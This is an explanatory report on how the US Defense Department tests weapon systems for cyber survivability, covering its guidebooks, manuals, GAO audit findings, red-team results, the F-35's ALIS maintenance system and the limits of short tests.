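The present rules date from December 9, 2024. DoD Instruction 5000.98 sets the general policy for operational and live-fire testing, and Manual 5000.99 explains how to test survivability. That manual canceled the 2018 memorandum and was one of several issued that day, including one on AI. The Department's Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook of February 2025 now gives the working procedure for cyber tests. The services also have their own instructions. OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test agency, issued the fourth version of its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* in October 2025, with a new section on the work that follows a test.

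Manual 5000.99 lists cyberattack alongside kinetic threats such as missiles and shells, electromagnetic threats such as jamming and lasers, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each kind of threat that applies, testers assess susceptibility, vulnerability and recoverability, and count casualties where relevant. For the command post, testers would ask whether the intruder gets in, what the intruder can shut down and how soon the air picture returns.

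The two-stage structure now extends beyond cyber. The Department of Defense divides survivability tests into cooperative and adversarial ones. Cooperative tests include penetration tests and controlled damage tests, in which engineers deliberately damage a vehicle or ship to study the result. In adversarial tests, a unit carries out a mission against a simulated enemy.

Before planning these tests, a group that includes testers, users and engineers works out which functions the mission depends on and how an enemy might attack them. Programs repeat this analysis as the weapon and the threats change. In the command post, the group would ideally have found the connection between the laptop and the air picture before anybody tried a password. For programs on the oversight list, test agencies must submit their final plans to DOT&E at least 30 days before a test. Program managers must also pass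 cyber results to the officials who grant authorizations to operate, so those officials no longer have to rely only on a review of controls.

Testers also have to consider attacks that combine several kinds of threat. The raid on the port was one such attack, and blank screens matter most when missiles are already on their way. The unit could have passed separate cyber and missile tests and still lost the port.

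The manual contains no formula for combining the threats. Testers report how each one affects the unit's mission, and the evaluators have to weigh the results. The required data also differ by threat. For kinetic threats, testers report the probability that the enemy hits the system, with its uncertainty. For cyberattacks, they report whether the defenses stopped each of the red team's actions and how long detection took, but not the probability that an attack succeeds.

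## From 2015: cyber requirements and tests during development

Operational cyber tests come late in a weapons program. If the red team finds then that two computers should never have shared a network, the repair may need new wiring, new software and a repeat of tests the weapon has already passed. The Department of Defense therefore tried to find flaws during development, which testers call "shifting left" because project schedules run from left to right. Its main tool was the Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook, which it issued in July 2015 and revised in April 2018 and February 2020.

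### The six phases

The guidebook divides cyber testing into six phases. The first four take place during development, and the last two are the cooperative and adversarial assessments.

| Phase | What testers start from | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the cybersecurity requirements | Requirements documents | A plan for tests by the manufacturer and the government |
| 2. Characterize the attack surface | Designs, missions and information about the threat | A list of ways in, and plans to measure what an attacker could do to the mission |
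| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | Early components and prototypes | Flaws for the engineers to fix, and retests of the repairs |
| 4. Adversarial developmental test | A system complete enough to perform its critical functions | Evidence of how attacks affect those functions |
| 5. Cooperative assessment | Data from all earlier tests, plus new ones in operational conditions | Remaining vulnerabilities, and reconnaissance for the red team |
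| 6. Adversarial assessment | A unit equipped with the system | Mission effects, and a measure of how well the defenders coped |

In the earlier invented example, the air defense command post's maintenance laptops still use the factory password. In phase 1, testers of such a post check whether the requirements cover cyberattack. If they don't, there is still time to change them. In phase 2, the testers list everything that exchanges data with the post, including the laptops, and trace which connections lead to the air picture. In phase 3, they try the factory password on a prototype. The manufacturer can then remove it from the software, so that no later update brings it back. In phase 4, an attacking team blanks the screens during a simulated raid, and the testers find that the crew needs four minutes to switch to the backup. The designers may still be able to provide a faster backup.

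The Department of Defense told testers to repeat phases 1 and 2 before each later phase, because both the design and the threat change. Many program offices ran those two phases in parallel. Testers also repeated phases 3 and 4 as the manufacturer built more of the system. The 2020 revision gave manufacturers a larger part, with both advice on their own tests and repairs and suggested wording for contracts.

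### Attacking a weapon on paper

In the first two phases, testers have little or nothing to attack. To decide which flaws would matter most, programs can hold a cyber table top, a structured wargame in which people attack and defend a system on paper. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), the fourth version since 2018, describes an operational team that carries out a realistic mission, an opposing team that tries to stop it by cyberattack, and a leadership team that runs the exercise.

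The process has four steps. During preparation, the organizers choose the teams, set the scope and give each side its mission. The participants gather documents and do reconnaissance on the system. Then the teams play the exercise. Much of the analysis comes afterwards, in three working meetings, where participants record how each attack gets in, how it moves to other parts of the system and what it does there. They also judge how likely each attack is and how much it would harm the mission, and plot it on a five-by-five grid. In the last step, they rank their recommendations by priority and brief the engineers and executives.

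Suppose the command post exists only as drawings, and the opposing team proposes three attacks. In the first, someone uses a maintenance laptop to shut down the air picture during a raid. The participants score this 4 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 for impact. In the second, a supplier's employee hides a fault in a radar chip, which they score 1 and 5. In the third, an intruder scrambles the spare-parts records, which they score 4 and 2. The laptop attack ranks highest, so the program should test that connection early and probably redesign it. For a post guarding the inland depot against slow drones, the operational team might give the same attack an impact of 2.

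These scores are judgments. Nobody has yet timed the switch to the backup, so the crew has to guess whether it takes seconds or minutes. The ranking also depends on the quality of what the engineers have to bring to the exercise, which is a description of the attack surface, an analysis of which functions are critical and a threat assessment.

A more serious limit is that the players can rank only the attacks they think of. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), the manual that now governs cyber tests during development, partly addresses this by requiring that the results of such exercises "inform, and not limit" later testing. Test teams must check the players' predictions and also look for vulnerabilities the players missed.

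The Department of War describes table tops as highly effective for deciding what to test, and cheaper than other ways of assessing cyber risk to missions. This is the view of the office that publishes the guide, but the claim about cost is easy to believe because a table top takes people's time and doesn't use up any prototypes.

### Requirements that a tester can use

A tabletop exercise can convince engineers that a blank screen would lose the battle, but the manufacturer has to act only if the contract requires it. The contract depends on the requirements the military sets for the weapon. In February 2015 the Joint Staff added cyber survivability to its requirements manual, as part of the key performance parameter for survivability. In January 2017 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior military panel that approves requirements, approved an update encouraging programs to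 use a new guide to the Cyber Survivability Endorsement.

The Endorsement is the cyber part of the survivability parameter. The Joint Staff developed the guide with the Department's cybersecurity office, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency to make cyber survivability part of a weapon's design as early as possible. Engineers use the parameter to define ten more specific attributes, grouped by whether they help prevent, mitigate or recover from attacks. They then set performance measures for these attributes according to the risk.

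Sarah Standard, the cybersecurity technical director in the Pentagon's developmental test office, assessed the Endorsement in a 2021 briefing, *Cyber Testing*. She counted its attention to missions and threats as a strength, as well as programs' ability to tailor the ten attributes. But only joint programs, or programs of interest to more than one service, had to go through the Joint Staff's requirements process. The services were moving toward requiring the Endorsement for all their programs. She also thought the Endorsement was too closely coupled to the security controls of the Risk Management Framework.

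An attribute still has to be turned into a requirement that can be tested. According to HSToday, contractors told GAO that requests for proposals commonly contained statements such as "be cyber resilient," and that they could not tell from these what the government wanted or how to design it. Testers can't easily use such statements either, because no result would clearly count as a failure. A usable requirement for the command post might be that after an intruder shuts down the main display, the crew must have the air picture back within 60 seconds in at least nine trials out of ten. The manufacturer would then know it has to build a fast backup, and the tester could fail a system that takes four minutes.

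A requirement to recover from an attack is easier to write than one to keep intruders out. Testers can shut down the display themselves and time the crew's recovery, and for a given kind of damage the attacker's skill hardly affects that time. Keeping intruders out depends much more on the intruder, so a testable requirement would have to describe one, for example a person who can reach the laptop, has no account, uses only techniques that need no formal training and has 40 hours. The system meets the requirement if a test team working within those limits fails to get in.

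In 2021 Standard called the engineering standards for resilience immature. People in the field were still asking what "resilience" and "survivability" meant and how to measure them. So six years after the requirements manual changed, a program manager trying to write a good cyber requirement had few established examples to copy.

### What the contracts left out

In March 2021 GAO published a study of how cyber requirements reached weapons contractors. The auditors looked closely at five major programs, which Defense Daily listed as a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Three of the five contracts had no cyber requirements when awarded. The government later added requirements to three contracts, but some of those requirements were vague. None of the five contracts specified how the product had to perform for the government to accept it.

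GAO chose the five programs to cover different services and kinds of weapon, so the result of three out of five is not an estimate for the whole Department. The auditors left out classified material because of the pandemic, and they did not examine testing in depth. But they also spoke to ten defense contractors, ten legal and consulting organizations and many officials, and the complaint about vague requirements came from companies outside the five programs' offices.

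Adding a requirement late costs more because a contractor has to deliver only what it agreed to. If the government asks for more afterwards, it may have to negotiate extra time and money. GAO quoted the Department's own guidance: "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." A senior official told the auditors that cyber requirements were difficult to standardize, which is partly a fair defense. A missile and a ship face different attackers and can tolerate different kinds of failure, so the same wording won't work for both. That is a good reason to tailor requirements to each program, but it is a weaker explanation for why three contracts had no cyber requirements.

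The study also found that the selected programs had done, or planned to do, more cyber testing during development than earlier programs had. But a manufacturer could find flaws in a weapon during those tests and have no contractual duty to fix them.

Of the four services in the study, only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on putting cyber requirements into contracts. GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps write their own. The Army did so in March 2022. The next month, the Navy issued an instruction that treated cybersecurity as part of engineering but did not cover contracts. In May 2026, Navy officials told GAO that they expected to finish the guidance for both the Navy and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal 2028, seven and a half years after the recommendation.

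### Authorization as the goal

In her briefing, three months after GAO's study, Standard said that contracts for developmental testing came to focus on getting an authorization to operate after 2015, and still did in 2021. Under such contracts, testers scanned for known vulnerabilities and engineers applied the Department's standard security settings to each product. In operational tests, red teams then broke into authorized systems, typically with low-level techniques.

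Standard thought the intentions had been good, but that money and people were insufficient or came too late. Training focused entirely on the Risk Management Framework, which people treated as a separate effort alongside the engineering. They left it to the "program cyber person" and assumed it was enough. The threat and the mission took "a back seat" to the authorization.

The incentives probably mattered as much as the training. A program needed an authorization, whereas the developmental cyber tests were described in a guidebook, and a manager who is short of time will do the compulsory work first. The Department had tried to prevent this in at least one area, business systems, where its 2017 instruction told the officials who approve them to avoid tailoring cyber tests solely to the authorization.

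Standard's briefing also lists eleven "excuses" for avoiding cyber tests, which the operational test agencies collected from programs in about 2017 and 2018. Several programs said, in effect, that the rules did not apply to them, because the program was not on the oversight list or the procedure was "only a guidebook." One program had a master test plan that did not mention cyber tests, and another had no master plan. A program with users in several services argued that the Endorsement did not apply because the program was "just a business system."

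Others believed somebody had already done the work, citing their authorization, security inherited from another system, or the federal approval program for cloud services. Still others said that arranging a test took too long, that testers could not make up requirements, or that the request for proposals had not covered testing.

The list is one-sided because testers compiled it and chose the label. It also does not show how common each excuse was. The last complaint is reasonable from a manager's point of view, since a contractor can charge for work outside the contract. The argument about the master plan is weaker because the program office writes that plan, so it could leave out cyber tests and then cite the omission as a reason not to do them.

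### The case for control reviews

The Department should not cut back on control reviews. GAO recalled in 2021 that the flaws testers had used to take over weapons were often basic ones, such as badly managed passwords and unencrypted communications. A competent control review should catch these without a skilled attacker. Software can also compare thousands of machines with a list of approved settings, so every program can have at least that check. If it takes a day and removes the easy ways in, the red team can spend its time on attacks that only it could find.

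But the record Standard described weakens this argument. If low-level techniques still worked against authorized systems, the reviews were missing common, easily exploited faults, or programs were accepting them, or the faults came back after review. Standard concluded, as officials had told GAO in 2018, that controls are necessary but not sufficient, and that seems right.

### From six phases to a repeated cycle

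The six phases suited programs that moved from one formal milestone to the next, but by 2020 many programs did not work that way. Congress had created a faster route that aimed to field new weapons within five years of an approved requirement, and some software teams released new versions continuously. In its 2020 guidebook, the Department of Defense kept the phases but redrew them so that they were not tied to any particular way of buying weapons.

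The replacement took a long time. In 2021 Standard expected a third version of the guidebook that November. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Department's buyers, later announced that a manual and guidebook would come out in spring 2024. Standard (2025) reported in July 2025 that the manual had passed its legal review. It took effect on February 25, 2026, as Manual 5000.103.

The phases are gone, along with names such as "cooperative vulnerability identification." Testers now plan, prepare, execute, evaluate and report, and then start again as the system changes. The Department of War's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* lists six recurring parts of the planning. Testers examine the requirements, the threat, the attack surface, the critical functions and the results of earlier tests, and they assess the cyber risks to the mission, for example with a table-top exercise.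 Most of this is the old phases 1 and 2 under other names. The practical difference is that a program no longer finishes a phase and moves on. A new software release, a new kind of attack or a change of mission can be a reason to test again, even after the weapon is in service.

### What the 2026 manual requires

The manual applies to every system in the Department, from research prototypes to weapons already in use, so being off the oversight list is no longer an excuse for skipping tests. Several of its other rules also seem to respond to Standard's list. Programs had used authorization as a reason to skip testing. The Department of War now requires cyber developmental testing before every authorization decision, and the authorization process "will not replace or supersede" the tests. Program managers have to give the authorizing official all current results.

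A cyber working group has to exist before the first request for proposals goes out. It helps write requirements that testers can measure and recommends changes to those they can't. It also works with the contracting officer on the contract, which should require the manufacturer to test the system repeatedly and let the government watch. The contract should also give government testers access to the manufacturer's facilities and make the manufacturer responsible for repairs if the government rejects the system over exploitable flaws. The government tests a product before accepting it, and the test team recommends whether to accept it or send it back.

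Test teams must be independent of the developers, and they may not leave out a component because they know it will fail. Otherwise, a program could keep its worst part out of the report. Testers try several vulnerabilities at once to see how they combine, and check that repairs have not created new weaknesses. The manual does not replace the operational test, and testers must finish verifying the repairs before the last readiness review for it. The manual also partly addresses the complaint about slow coordination, because a test on a closed range needs neither an authorization nor a certified red team.

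The working group's list of things an enemy might attack now includes artificial intelligence. The Department of War tells the group to consider poisoned training data, altered analytics and model theft.

Under the War Department's cyber developmental test and evaluation manual, officials have to receive the test results, but a bad result does not oblige them to stop a program or refuse an authorization. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, overstated the connection by writing that the manual ties performance directly to decisions about production, fielding and risk. The Under Secretary for research and engineering approves the cyber test plan for one category of major programs and only advises on others on the oversight list. For programs off the list, each service or agency decides who approves the plan. Program managers have to find the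 money and book the test teams, which the manual describes as in short supply and high demand.

It is too early to know whether any of this works. Most weapons now nearing operational tests have contracts that predate the manual, and the Navy's guidance on writing better contracts is two years away. If the new rules succeed, red teams should find fewer default passwords and other basic flaws in the operational tests of the early 2030s. Outsiders may have trouble checking this, because the operational test office's unclassified annual reports, the obvious place to look, disappeared from its website in 2026.

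## 2012 to 2025: what the cyber tests found

Little of the reporting on cyber tests of individual weapons is public, because it describes flaws that an enemy could use. A review that GAO published in October 2018 is a rare public account. Its auditors read cybersecurity assessment reports on selected weapons that the Department tested during development between 2012 and 2017. They also interviewed officials from the military test organizations, the National Security Agency and nine program offices.

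GAO found that nearly all the major programs that went through operational testing in those years had mission-critical vulnerabilities, flaws that could stop the weapon from doing its job. DOT&E had reported much the same in its annual report for 2017.

The auditors did not name the weapons, and they kept some details vague for security reasons. Some programs may have fixed their flaws before the weapons entered service. Because weapons take so long to develop, the results mostly reflect designs from before the Department began adding cyber requirements in 2015, so they serve better as a baseline than as a measure of those reforms.

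### How the testers got in

In one test, two people gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control of it in a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, where it could watch their screens in real time and manipulate the system. A third made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue. One team copied 100 gigabytes of data.

Most of this took little skill. The Department sorts attackers into four tiers (nascent, limited, moderate and advanced), and GAO found that the teams used tools and techniques from the nascent to the moderate tier. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, so the testers looked it up on the internet. In some cases a simple scan shut down parts of the system, and the testers had to stop one test over safety concerns after a scan. Most attackers would start with a scan,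 so a weapon with this weakness could fail before the main attack begins.

Some weapons did better. One kept remote attackers out satisfactorily but failed against insiders and near-siders, so an enemy would have needed somebody close to the equipment. That makes an attack harder, but not much harder if contractors visit the weapon every week.

The password that a team guessed in nine seconds comes from the same set of reports. GAO printed the test official's objection to timing break-ins in a footnote, and explained that it had included the example only to show how easy access had been. The objection is sound when the times are long, but a very short time is still informative. If two people with simple tools need only an hour, the weapon can't stop even a weak attacker, and more patient enemies are a greater threat.

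### Crews that did not notice

One team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks. Another was deliberately "noisy," making no effort to hide, and the defenders still missed it. A third rebooted a system to imitate an attack that makes a computer unavailable. The operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

The automatic defenses sometimes picked up activity that the operators missed. In one test, the intrusion detection software correctly identified the team's activity, but its warning indicator was always red and the operators had stopped paying attention to it. In several other tests, the system's logs recorded the team's activity, but nobody read them. One system had no written procedure for reviewing its logs.

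When a crew missed an attack, the testers told the crew about it so that they could still assess its response. Some crews could not respond effectively even then. One crew noticed the intrusion attempts and tried to block the testers, who easily got around it. Another needed outside help to restore its system.

These may be the most useful results in the review. A reviewer with a checklist would have credited those systems with a working intrusion detector and log, though neither was helping anyone. The results also depend less on the attacker's skill than a break-in does, since a crew that misses a noisy intruder will very probably miss a quiet one. Some remedies are cheap, such as training operators to read the logs or adjusting a detector that gives constant warnings.

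The crash is a harder case because the operators drew a sensible conclusion from experience, and better cyber training might not have changed it. When software regularly crashes for no known reason, a crew can mistake an attack for another ordinary crash. Reliability, which testers had measured for decades, therefore also affects whether a crew can recognize an attack.

### Whether the attacks were realistic

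Some program officials doubted that the tests had shown much. Officials from one program told GAO that the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Officials from another said the testers had asked for details of the system's design, and that an assessment was unrealistic if the program office had to point out the problem areas. The complaint has some merit, because a program manager has limited money for repairs and would reasonably prefer to spend it on defending against attacks that an enemy could carry out.

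The test organizations and the National Security Agency rejected it. They replied that real adversaries don't work under a test team's limits on time and money. Testers get the extra information and access so they can imitate moderate to advanced attackers more closely in the short time they have.

Enemies may also already have some of this information. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E led several teams that studied past breaches of defense contractors, according to *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of its annual report. The teams worked out how an adversary could combine the compromised documents to improve an attack on particular systems. For those programs, it would be hard to argue that only a tester could have seen the plans.

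The testers are mostly right. Many of their attacks needed no inside knowledge, since anyone can look up a default password, and access to design documents doesn't explain why a crew ignored a warning light. But their reply doesn't account for the effort an enemy would need to get information the testers were given, such as a network diagram. Nobody knows how much effort that is. A foreign intelligence service might get the diagram in two weeks, or never. So an attack that relied on the diagram is good evidence of what happens once an enemy knows that much, but weaker evidence of how likely an enemy is to know it.

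The testers said the extra access helped them imitate moderate to advanced enemies, but in the reports that GAO read, they tended to portray nascent to moderate ones. A team with excellent documents and simple tools resembles a disgruntled employee more than a foreign government. Testers can settle part of the dispute by recording which facts the program gave them and checking whether an outsider could have found those facts, for instance in the published maintenance documents that DOT&E urged testers to search in 2016.

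### More tests, and networks that were harder to enter

In fiscal 2018, DOT&E monitored more than 70 operational cyber tests across 38 programs (elsewhere in the same chapter the figure is "nearly 70"). That was the largest number up to then. The programs included Stryker armored vehicles, the P-8A patrol aircraft, the ground control system for GPS satellites, and the Army's personnel and pay system. A few years earlier, program offices had been trying to avoid these tests. The count shows that testing had become routine, but it doesn't measure how good the weapons were.

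The tests kept finding mission-critical vulnerabilities. But DOT&E also reported that red teams that year more often had difficulty breaking through network defenses or keeping the access they had gained, which it called "noteworthy and encouraging." Its assessments that year included more than 50 with the military commands and services.

It gave two explanations. Network defenses had improved, but the red teams had also had too little time to prepare the full range of attacks used by the enemy they were imitating. DOT&E warned that an incomplete imitation could give commanders false confidence. Similarly, if the truck testers drove more gently every year, their trucks would break down less often even if the trucks were no better. A truck's speed is easy to check, but there is no comparable measure of how well a red team has prepared.

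Another finding has the same problem. DOT&E analyzed exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2017 and found that defenders were getting better at detecting red teams, but a less prepared red team might also be easier to detect. The office's description of the successful defenses is somewhat better evidence of real improvement. Each had a knowledgeable operator with adequate technology and tools, as one would expect if the defenders' skill had made the difference. Simple attack techniques still threatened to disrupt missions "too often."

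Most of this evidence concerns the commands' networks, where defenders can change a setting in an afternoon. A weapon's defenses may depend on software the manufacturer wrote ten years ago, so weapons may not have improved as quickly.

### Survivability verdicts

DOT&E also judges whether each system it evaluates is survivable. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives these verdicts for fiscal 2016 to 2024 and for fiscal 2025, along with verdicts on the other two main qualities that operational testers assess.

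| Verdict | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 89 of 167 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Operationally suitable | 77 of 159 (48%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Survivable | 40 of 132 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Of the six systems that fell short on survivability in 2025, four were not survivable and two were partially survivable. DOT&E attributed these results primarily to cyber vulnerabilities. It gave no such breakdown for the 92 systems that fell short in the nine years before, so the 30 percent does not measure cybersecurity alone.

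Twelve systems are too few to show that the rise from 30 to 50 percent was progress. If each system still had a 30 percent chance of being judged survivable, six or more of the twelve would get that verdict about one time in eight by luck alone. A single different verdict would have moved the 2025 figure by eight percentage points.

The systems also differ from year to year because testers evaluate whichever ones have reached the right stage. These could be mostly software one year and mostly vehicles the next. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations in fiscal 2025, DOT&E had too little data to judge at least one of the three qualities, and the systems it did judge may not be typical of the rest. The oversight list also shrank that year.

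The other two rows of the table are another reason not to read the survivability figures as a trend. If all three rows showed trends, American weapons would have become much easier to defend in a single year, but also much worse at their missions and much harder to keep running. More likely, the percentages jump around because they come from small, changing groups of systems.

The red teams may have changed as well. If the 2025 teams had less time or fewer skilled people than earlier teams, more systems would have passed without being more secure.

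### The F-35, year by year

Following one program, the F-35 fighter, avoids the problem of changing samples, although its software changed constantly too. Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps F-35 squadrons have relied on the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) for maintenance, supply and training. ALIS connects the squadrons' computers, through a hub for each country, to a worldwide support network run by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. An attacker who can't reach an F-35 in flight might still be able to ground it by tampering with its maintenance records.

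One early problem appeared without any attack. In August 2015 US Cyber Command imposed new security requirements, and a Lockheed database of engine and airframe maintenance did not meet them. Carrier Management (2016), citing DOT&E's annual report, reported that this kept government staff from opening the database through government networks. The Pentagon and Lockheed therefore could not hold their planned reviews of maintenance records.

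By 2018, DOT&E was reporting that the F-35 program still had not fixed cyber vulnerabilities from past years, according to POGO's *F-35 Far from Ready to Face Current or Future Threats*.

DOT&E's *FY19 DOD Programs* repeats the complaint a year later. Testers had run a cooperative and an adversarial assessment of the laboratory that prepares the aircraft's mission data. They had also examined parts of the aircraft, including a datalink, the navigation system and the connections to its weapons, but could not test one of its digital radios because their test tool was not working. Earlier vulnerabilities had still not been fixed. In September 2019 the program canceled ALIS 3.6, which was supposed to fix cyber deficiencies and move the system to Windows 10. It planned smaller, more frequent updates instead, but DOT&E did not know how the program would get the fixes to the many systems already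 in use.

Testers finished the cyber tests required for the F-35's main operational test by the end of 2020. The cyber tests covered the aircraft, its training systems, the mission data laboratory and ALIS. In a later assessment of the aircraft's upgrades, DOT&E reported that testers had completed cyber tests of newer ALIS versions and the latest version of the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

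The fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* gives the first clear count of repairs in these accounts. In another round of both stages of testing on ALIS, testers confirmed that the program had fixed 12 reported cyber deficiencies, though numerous others remained across the program. The same round also led to multiple new deficiency reports on ALIS, according to the fiscal 2024 edition. The program closed several reports in 2024, but many remained open. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E wrote that the program had "made strides" in fixing many cyber deficiencies. Testers carried out only three of the nine cyber tests planned for that year and found additional deficiencies.

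DOT&E's published findings do not show whether ALIS became more secure. DOT&E gives the number of confirmed repairs in 2023, but otherwise uses words such as "several" and "many," and it does not publish how serious each flaw was. Fixing 12 minor flaws would not make up for finding two serious ones. A new flaw might also mean either that the latest software is worse or that the testers looked somewhere new.

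There is clearer evidence that repairs were slow. A major ALIS release that addressed critical cybersecurity problems began to reach squadrons in June 2024, almost five years after the program dropped ALIS 3.6. DOT&E does not say whether the 2024 release contained the fixes planned for 3.6. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E recommended for the fourth year in a row that the program correct its cyber deficiencies promptly and check the corrections before moving the software to ALIS's replacement.

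Testers also tried to find out how much the loss of ALIS would matter. The program had said an F-35 could operate for up to 30 days without a connection to ALIS, and in 2019 DOT&E wanted that claim tested. In August 2023 a test team operated aircraft for eight days with the squadron's ALIS equipment offline, which DOT&E counted as only part of what it required. The following summer, the team cut connections higher up in the network. A test like this shows how much a successful attack would hurt the squadron, whatever method the enemy used.

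### Who learned of the flaws, and what they did

The cyber tests found flaws that control reviews and program offices had missed, and brought them to the attention of people with the power to act. In fiscal 2018, for example, an assessment of a major command found several vulnerabilities that could affect its missions. The command's leaders reported the problem to their superiors and made the repairs a top priority. Within 60 days, the command had fixed every vulnerability identified in the assessment, and DOT&E's assessors had checked the repairs.

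The F-35 program took years to do work that this command did in two months. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a commander can often order a change to a network, while a change to ALIS requires a contractor to write new software and then roll it out to squadrons around the world. But the command's leaders also treated the findings as urgent, which weapon programs did not always do. GAO describes one program that had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, so the next test team was able to take control through the same flaws.

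DOT&E delivered its classified report on the F-35's main operational test in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March with many cyber deficiencies still unresolved. That decision may have been reasonable, since officials had to weigh those flaws against everything else they knew about the aircraft, but the details are secret. The test served its purpose by giving officials the evidence before they decided.

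The public evidence does not show whether the weapons in service became safer. In 2018 GAO thought it was too early to say whether the Department's new policies were improving weapons, because the changes to requirements applied mainly to new programs that might not reach operational testing for many years. The most convincing evidence would come from retesting a fielded weapon after several years, with a team of similar skill and access, and comparing how far the team got and what the crew could still do in each test.

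Even that would show only that the weapon had improved against the earlier kind of attacker. DOT&E estimated in 2018 that the defenses it was testing were not improving faster than the capabilities of potential enemies. A weapon could have half its flaws fixed over five years and still be easier for an enemy to disable than it was at the start.

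## 2018 to 2026: why the tests stayed limited

An enemy can study a weapon for years before attacking it, but officials told GAO for its 2018 review that most cyber assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks. In one test, outside events limited the team to 41 hours with the system.

Teams with so little time look for the easiest or most effective way in. That is a sensible use of 41 hours, but a team that gets in with a default password has little reason to spend the next day looking for a subtler flaw. The program then receives a list of the flaws the team used, and can mistake it for a complete list. DOT&E had noted that longer tests generally find more vulnerabilities, and officials told the auditors that the Department was running more of these longer tests.

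### What a ten-day test can miss

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a weapon has one serious flaw, and a team searching for it finds it at a constant rate of 0.05 per working day. The chance that the team misses the flaw on a given day is e^(−0.05), or about 95 percent. The chance that it misses the flaw ten days in a row is e^(−0.05) to the tenth power, which is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent. The team therefore has about a 39 percent chance of finding the flaw within ten days. Over t days, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.05t).

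| Working days of searching | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| 5 (about 41 hours) | 22% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 125 (about six months) | 99.8% |
| 250 (about a year) | more than 99.99% |

The calculation assumes that the rate never changes, that nobody repairs the flaw in the meantime, and that the enemy has the same skill and information as the testers. Real attackers may speed up as they learn a system or slow down as they run out of ideas. An enemy may lack the network diagrams that the program gave the testers, or may have better tools. So the exact percentages mean little, but the enemy's extra time can make up for a large handicap. An enemy working at a fifth of the testers' rate would still have about a 92 percent chance of finding the flaw within 250 days.

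A failed attack therefore proves little. Suppose officials initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the weapon has a particular flaw. If a ten-day test finds nothing, they should lower that estimate only to about 38 percent, because the team would often miss a flaw that was there. After 60 days without success, they could lower it to about 5 percent. But if finding the flaw takes a technique the team doesn't know, the team has no chance of finding it, and officials learn no more from 60 days of failure than from ten.

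Real weapons have many flaws, and some are much harder to find than others. Suppose a weapon has ten easy flaws, each of which the team finds at a rate of 0.5 a day, and ten hard ones, each found at a rate of 0.005 a day. A ten-day test finds nearly all the easy flaws and, on average, about half of one hard flaw. The program then repairs the flaws the team found. A second ten-day test finds only about half a flaw on average, compared with about ten the first time, so the program seems to have solved its problem. But about nine hard flaws remain, and an enemy with a year to search would almost certainly find at least one of them.

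Many of the flaws GAO described in its review were simple, such as default passwords. If programs fix those and the tests stay short, later test teams will report fewer flaws even if the weapons still can't withstand a patient enemy.

### Networks closed to the testers

Some teams were also not allowed to attack parts of the system. Test agency officials told GAO that they could not fully assess one weapon because it used its contractor's corporate network, which was off limits. Security rules kept another team from attacking through classified networks. Several tests limited or simulated the weapon's connections to other systems. The teams generally did not attack industrial control systems or devices that don't use the internet, and none of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts.

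These limits had practical reasons. A company would reasonably hesitate to let a military team attack the network that runs the rest of its business. But an enemy might reach the weapon through that network, and the testers could not find out whether such an attack would work.

The problem grew as the Department moved secret data to commercial clouds, which are computers it rents from companies such as Amazon. In fiscal 2021, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* reported that contracts with cloud vendors did not let the Department independently test the vendors' infrastructure. Several contractors had offered to let military red teams work alongside their own. DOT&E welcomed this as a first step but did not consider it equal to an independent test, presumably because the company would still have a say in what the joint team attacked.

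Two years later, the Department's main cloud contracts and recent legislation did require realistic, independent assessments. But limited access was still preventing them, according to the fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*. The Department's policy in *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* also calls for every cloud contract to provide for tests by a certified red team. Such a clause gives testers the right to ask for access, but someone still has to arrange it with the vendor and find a team.

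In its annual report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E still listed "networks or sub-systems off-limits to cyber testing" among the limitations of that year's tests. DOT&E did not say in its summary how many tests this affected. It judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, proportions similar to those of the previous nine years. It also often approved test plans with conditions, for example because a plan did not cover survivability across all the systems connected to the weapon.

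Even a red team that breaks into a system may have to stop before it does any damage. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* reports that most exercises and tests did not let red teams cause major disruption, so crews had no chance to show that they could recover from it. Commanders' reluctance was understandable, because they run exercises to train people in many things, and a headquarters whose computers are down for three days can't practice much else. But DOT&E had been pointing out this lack of realism for more than a decade, and in fiscal 2021 it repeated its warning about false confidence.

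Short tests also made recovery hard to measure. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E saw very few recoveries from cyberattacks, partly because detecting an attack and restoring the system could take longer than the exercise or test.

### Red teams and foreign governments

By 2018, DOT&E wanted testers to consider an advanced attacker for every system. But in fiscal 2019, it wrote that most certified red teams worked at the moderate threat level or below, and that none could routinely imitate an advanced government attacker. It had monitored more than 60 operational cyber tests in 36 programs that year, and in most of them the simulated threat was much weaker than an advanced enemy.

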